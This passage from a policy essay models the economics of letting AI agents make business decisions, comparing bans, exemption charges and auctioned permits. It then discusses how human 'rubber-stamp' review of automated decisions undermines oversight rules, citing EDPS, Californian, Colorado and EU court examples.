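The one exception is the earlier version of the model in which the seventy value deciding at 35 and would go on deciding as long as most of the trade did. If everyone has already delegated and the permissions expire on different days, each owner sees 99 rivals with agents and renews. If all the permissions expire on the same day, and the regulator publishes how many owners intend to renew before anyone has to commit, the seventy can see that they are a majority. Each can then stop delegating and get 123 instead of 100. This works without a ban, but only if the seventy believe one another's announcements.

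### Paying for an exemption

Charging for exemptions can prevent the unravelling that happens when they are free. Suppose the law requires owners to decide for themselves, but sells exemptions at 25 a year and divides the money equally among all hundred owners. Each of the thirty earns at least 30 more by delegating and avoids a burden of 10, so delegating is worth at least 40 to them and they buy the exemption. Delegating is worth at most 20 to each of the seventy, so they keep deciding for themselves. The thirty pay 750 in total, which gives every owner 7.5.

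| | Free delegation | Ban | Charge of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner who values deciding | 100 | 120 | 115.5 |
| Each owner who finds it a burden | 100 | 90 | 103.5 |
| All hundred owners | 10,000 | 11,100 | 11,190 |
| Owners and customers, if customers could gain 3,000 | 13,000 | 11,100 | 12,090 |

With the charge, all hundred owners do better than under free delegation, and the thirty who pay to delegate also do better than under a ban. The charge therefore answers the liberty objection unusually well. The thirty can still complain about paying for something that wrongs nobody, but without the charge the seventy would delegate too, and the thirty would have 100 instead of 103.5. The seventy would prefer a ban, so they might well lobby for a charge so high that nobody could pay it.

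The last row of the table depends on how much customers gain. If their gains rise in proportion to the share of shops that delegate, and *G* is the gain when every shop delegates, then free delegation is worth 10,000 + *G* to owners and customers together, and the charge is worth 11,190 + 0.3*G*. Free delegation is better when *G* is above 1,700, or $17 per customer a year. At the earlier estimate of 3,000, the charge would do more harm than good, so like a ban it makes sense only in trades where agents mainly take customers from one another. But the charge is better than a ban no matter how much customers gain.

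Some owners would need a free exemption. For example, an owner with failing eyesight may depend on an agent to read his invoices, and shouldn't have to pay for that.

A charge would be the wrong remedy for dismissals. If an employer pays for permission to dismiss people without review, and other employers share the money, the dismissed workers are no better off.

### What the regulator would have to know

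A charge of 25 works because it falls between what delegating is worth to the two groups. If the charge is below 13, all hundred owners pay it and get their money back, and nothing changes. Between 13 and 20, the result depends on what owners expect of one another, since the seventy refrain from delegating only if most of them believe the others will too. A charge much above 40 has the same effect as a ban.

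To answer the thirty's complaint, the scheme also has to leave them better off. Each of them pays the whole charge and gets 30% of it back, which leaves him with 121 minus 70% of the charge. If the charge is above 30, he ends up with less than the 100 he would have with no law. The regulator therefore has to set the charge between 20 and 30.

To find that range, the regulator would have to know how much more an owner earns by delegating, how this changes as others delegate, and how many owners value deciding and by how much. Asking owners won't help much, because those who want protection have a reason to exaggerate. In experiments, the value of control varied widely between people and situations, so a figure from another trade would be a poor guide. The regulator would also need to know where the delegators' advantage comes from to tell whether customers were losing more than owners gained.

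The right charge would also soon be out of date. If better agents made delegating worth another 15 a year, each of the seventy would value it at 28 while the thirty were delegating. All seventy would then buy the exemption at 25, and the money would just circulate among the people paying it.

Selling a fixed number of permits avoids some of this. Suppose the regulator auctions thirty permits, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The thirty outbid the seventy, and the price is 13, the most any of the seventy would bid. After the regulator shares out the money, every owner has 111.9. If agents improve, the price of a permit rises but the number of delegators stays the same.

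Mistakes also do less damage with permits than with a charge. If the regulator sold sixty permits instead of thirty, every owner would still have 105.6, but a charge set slightly too low would achieve nothing. Singapore has limited the number of cars in this way since 1990. A rich chain could buy permits just to keep them from its rivals, so the law would have to limit how many anyone could hold.

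### The reviewer who only clicks

All six designs depend on telling a human decision from an AI decision that somebody has approved without review. A shop owner could approve the agent's whole price list with one tap and keep his "run by people" label. An employer could have a supervisor sign each dismissal without reading it. A bank could put a clerk between the model and the applicant and argue that the decision was no longer "solely" automated. A saver could have another agent renew her permission.

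The charge for exemption is particularly easy to avoid, and it can't deter anyone by more than the cost of the cheapest way to avoid it. If an owner can pay someone 5 a year to press "approve", he has no reason to pay 25 for the right to delegate openly. The thirty would stop paying the charge, and each of the seventy would gain 8 by pretending to decide.

A reviewer can also fail while acting in good faith. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reviews such cases in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over suspects whom an algorithm had scored for risk, but they frequently followed the score. The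 EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. It thinks that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

Newer laws try to define what counts as a real human review. California requires the reviewer to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Mondaq adds that regulators may have grounds to infer rubber-stamping if a reviewer never departs from the system's recommendation. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22, which makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign off on the score. Colorado's law still covers a system with a human reviewer if the system's output materially influences the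 decision.

Colorado's first draft rules went further. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who hadn't made the original decision and didn't work under the person who had. The reviewer also couldn't use another automated decision system and had to give reasons specific to the case. But the statute excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, so a reviewer could apparently still read an AI summary of a worker's file. If the summary left out the sick parent, the reviewer wouldn't know to ask about them.

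Such rules are practical when a reviewer can spend an hour on each case, but not for a supermarket with 30,000 products. Spending twenty seconds on each price would take 167 hours, and no inspector could establish whether a manager had really thought about a particular price.

For shops, it may be better to regulate something an inspector can see. Austria allows petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. A similar rule for grocers would remove some of an agent's advantage over an owner who reviews his own prices, and anyone could check compliance by looking at the shelf prices. Every owner would still be free to delegate. But the rule wouldn't help with purchasing, and the rival with an agent would still employ fewer managers.
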